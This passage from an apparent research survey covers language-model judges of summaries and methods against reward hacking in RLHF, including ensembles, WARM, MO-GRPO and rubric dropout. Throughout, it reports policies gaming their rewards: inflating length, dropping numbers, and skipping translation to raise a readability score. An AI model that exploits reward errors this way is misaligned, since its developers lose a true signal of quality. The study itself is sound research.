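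Precision fell while recall held steady, so the added words don't match the reference. They could be padding, errors or true details that the reference omits, and the only way to tell which is to read the summaries. The rising win rate under the model judge suggests that the judge and the reward model share a bias, probably toward longer summaries. Rerunning the judge on summaries of matched length would test this.

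If the evaluators choose A because people liked it most, its 62% win rate is probably slightly too high, for the reason given at the start of this section. They should report one from new comparisons.

### Do language-model judges solve the problem?

A prompted language model can judge far more summaries than people can for the same money, but how well it agrees with human raters depends heavily on who they are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Qwen2.5 models rate the 1,600 SummEval summaries, then compared the ratings with those of SummEval's three experts and five crowd workers.

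| Correlation with | Experts' average | Crowd workers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| One member of the same panel, compared with the others | 0.76 | 0.62 |

A larger judge agreed much better with the experts but no better with the crowd. The crowd workers agreed with one another, so their ratings weren't random. But which system had written a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 27% for the experts. The crowd's ratings depended more on the article, so they were almost useless for comparing systems. The experts' 0.76 is probably somewhat inflated, because they saw each other's scores before their second round. The judges are modest open models, so newer ones may agree better with experts.

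Other checks from 2026 found judges close to human agreement on some qualities. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, which studied summaries of several videos, a judge's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the average of three annotators' scores. Pairs of annotators had correlations of 0.72 to 0.78, and the researchers considered the judge comparable to the lower end of that range. This comparison favors the judge, because the average of three people's scores is less noisy than one person's scores. A fourth annotator who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another would have a correlation of about 0.83 with their average.

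*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) tested a judge of meeting summaries on 741 individual facts. The judge agreed with two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other on completeness, but less well on conciseness and faithfulness. Its weakness on faithfulness matters because ROUGE and BERTScore also tend to miss false statements.

Better prompting can make judges more consistent. Zarei and colleagues found that when the order of the summaries changed the verdict, judges usually favored the one placed next to the article in the prompt. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% when the researchers allowed the answer "equal" and asked the judge to reflect on each criterion before choosing. They did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so their results don't show whether the judges also became more accurate.

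Judges may also prefer their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues reported this bias in 2024, but later results are mixed:

- *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared each model's ratings of its own summaries with other models' ratings of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more generous to itself than the others were, while Llama-3.1-70B was harsher.
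- Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the one model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries.
- *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) used over 94,000 judgments between human and machine summaries. The less the two summaries' wording overlapped, the more often judges chose the machine's. This held for all but one of the judges, even when a small model had written the summary.

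A model that prefers its own summaries isn't necessarily biased, since those summaries may be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. The same caution applies to *Blind to the Human Touch* because it used CNN/DailyMail, where people also prefer many machine summaries to the references. A possible bias toward machine text in general is a particular concern for policies evaluated only by their win rate over human references, as in many TL;DR experiments.

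Language-model judges are therefore useful as held-out metrics, but they don't replace human comparisons. A judge also stops being an independent check once it supplies the reward. In the main medical run by Yang and colleagues, the policy learned to score well with GPT-4o-mini, the reward judge, while its scores from Claude fell.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Researchers have tested KL penalties, early stopping, reward-model ensembles and weight averaging on summaries. The evidence for MO-GRPO and rubric dropout, the newer methods described below, comes from other tasks.

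A KL penalty and early stopping both keep the policy close to its starting model. They add little compute, although the penalty requires running the starting model alongside the policy.

Neither method corrects the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty also discourages changes that would reliably improve the output. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) add that it can leave a policy undertrained and that someone has to choose the penalty's strength. The reward can't guide that choice, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked.

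Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, which calculates the number of samples at which true quality peaks in best-of-n sampling. They used it in their TL;DR demonstration, where they knew the true scores. In practice, someone would have to label enough high-scoring summaries to locate the peak.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each summary with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five models score a faulty summary 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and all five score a sound one 0.7. The faulty summary has the higher average (0.8 against 0.7), but the sound one has the higher median (0.7 against 0) and the higher average minus standard deviation (0.7 against −0.8).

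Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so a median of raw scores from several models would be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding $\eta\,(r_w + r_l)^2$ to the training loss, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected summaries and $\eta$ is a small weight. This term pulls the sum of the two scores toward zero.

They then used ensembles of five to pick the best of several TL;DR summaries. The win rates are against the SFT model, as judged by the larger reward model.

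| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs, averaged | 90% |

PaLM 2 also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models. More cautious ways of combining scores added little, and the plain average was usually among the best methods. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score fell with ensembles from different pretraining runs only when their members were of the smallest size. It fell most often with single models. Ensembles helped little on XSum with a reward for factual accuracy, where every model rewarded the simple strategy of writing less.

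Ensembles of reward models did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. On TL;DR, training against an ensemble still doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest passage they shared with the post. On XSum, the summaries quickly stopped including numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their agreement gives false confidence.

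*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the same conclusion. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward, including any bias in that average.

A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* illustrates how quickly the benefit runs out. Wang and colleagues considered $m$ equally good scorers that choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each scorer's margin in favor of the right answer averages 1, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two scorers is $\eta$. If the margins are normally distributed, the ensemble chooses correctly with probability

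$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, a single scorer is right 84% of the time. Five independent scorers are right 99% of the time, but five with a correlation of 0.5 reach only 90%, and no number of them can exceed 92%.

The cost is also high. An ensemble of five must score every summary five times, and the best version required five separate pretraining runs.

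### Averaging the weights

Weight averaged reward models (WARM) avoid the extra scoring. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, settings such as the learning rate, and the starting SFT checkpoint. They then averaged the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a single reward model. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point keeps the models close enough that the averaged model is at least as accurate as its members are on average, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense.

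"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" tests its method on summarization. A policy trained against a WARM reward model won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model, according to an automatic preference judge. When WARM averaged the weights of 6 or 10 reward models instead of 2, a separate control reward rose higher and took longer to fall, but still eventually fell.

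WARM trains every member but runs only one model afterwards. Ramé and colleagues argue that it handles wrong labels better than an ordinary ensemble, because averaging keeps what the runs have in common and weakens what only one run has memorized. By the same logic, it would keep a length bias that every run had learned. Its members also share their pretraining, and shared pretraining made the ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* less effective.

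### Normalizing several rewards

A developer can also split the reward into parts, such as accuracy, coverage and brevity, so that a model gains nothing by raising one at the expense of the others. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, so the one that varies most dominates the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a correlation of only 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second.

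Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, normalize each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i(y_g) - \text{mean}(R_i)}{\text{std}(R_i)}$$

Here $R_i(y_g)$ is reward $i$ for output $y_g$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the outputs in the group. In the example, both correlations become 0.71.

The MO-GRPO experiments on translation used BLEURT to reward accuracy and a second score to reward readability. Under ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to raise its readability score by not translating. When asked for Chinese, it wrote in another language 69% of the time, up from 15% before training, compared with 6% under MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, rated the GRPO model above the untrained one only 33% of the time, compared with 72% for the MO-GRPO model.

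Fixing the faulty reward with a penalty for non-Chinese text worked almost as well. With that penalty, ordinary GRPO reached a win rate of 71.5% and MO-GRPO reached 74.0%. The normalization therefore helps most when nobody has noticed the fault.

MO-GRPO needs no extra models, but it gives every reward equal influence, however unreliable or unimportant it is. It can also prevent progress, as it did on general instructions, where one reward favored long answers, the other penalized them, and both stayed close to their starting values. The researchers did no human evaluation and did not test the method on summaries. HVO addresses the same problem for summaries, but its results rest entirely on UniEval.

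### Rubric dropout

Some developers replace a single reward with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language-model judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The model being trained can learn shortcuts for satisfying general criteria such as "well-organized", which recur across many prompts. Yang and colleagues therefore removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt in a step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

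Without this protection, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions improved only at first. Claude's score for it on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table compares this run and a similar one on science questions with runs that dropped about half the criteria.

| Claude's score | Medical, no dropout | Medical, dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, dropout |
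|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest during training | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. In both subjects, the policy trained without dropout scored higher at its peak than the policy trained with dropout did on average late in training. A developer who can run an independent judge throughout training would gain more from stopping at the peak than from using dropout, which is more useful when the peak is unknown.

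Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens the method. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises that chance to 50%, and it gave better results in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

Rubric dropout adds almost no computation, since it needs no extra calls to the judge. But dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results late in training than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Each result also comes from a single training run. If only one criterion checks a summary's accuracy, randomly dropping half the criteria would leave accuracy unrewarded in about half the training steps.
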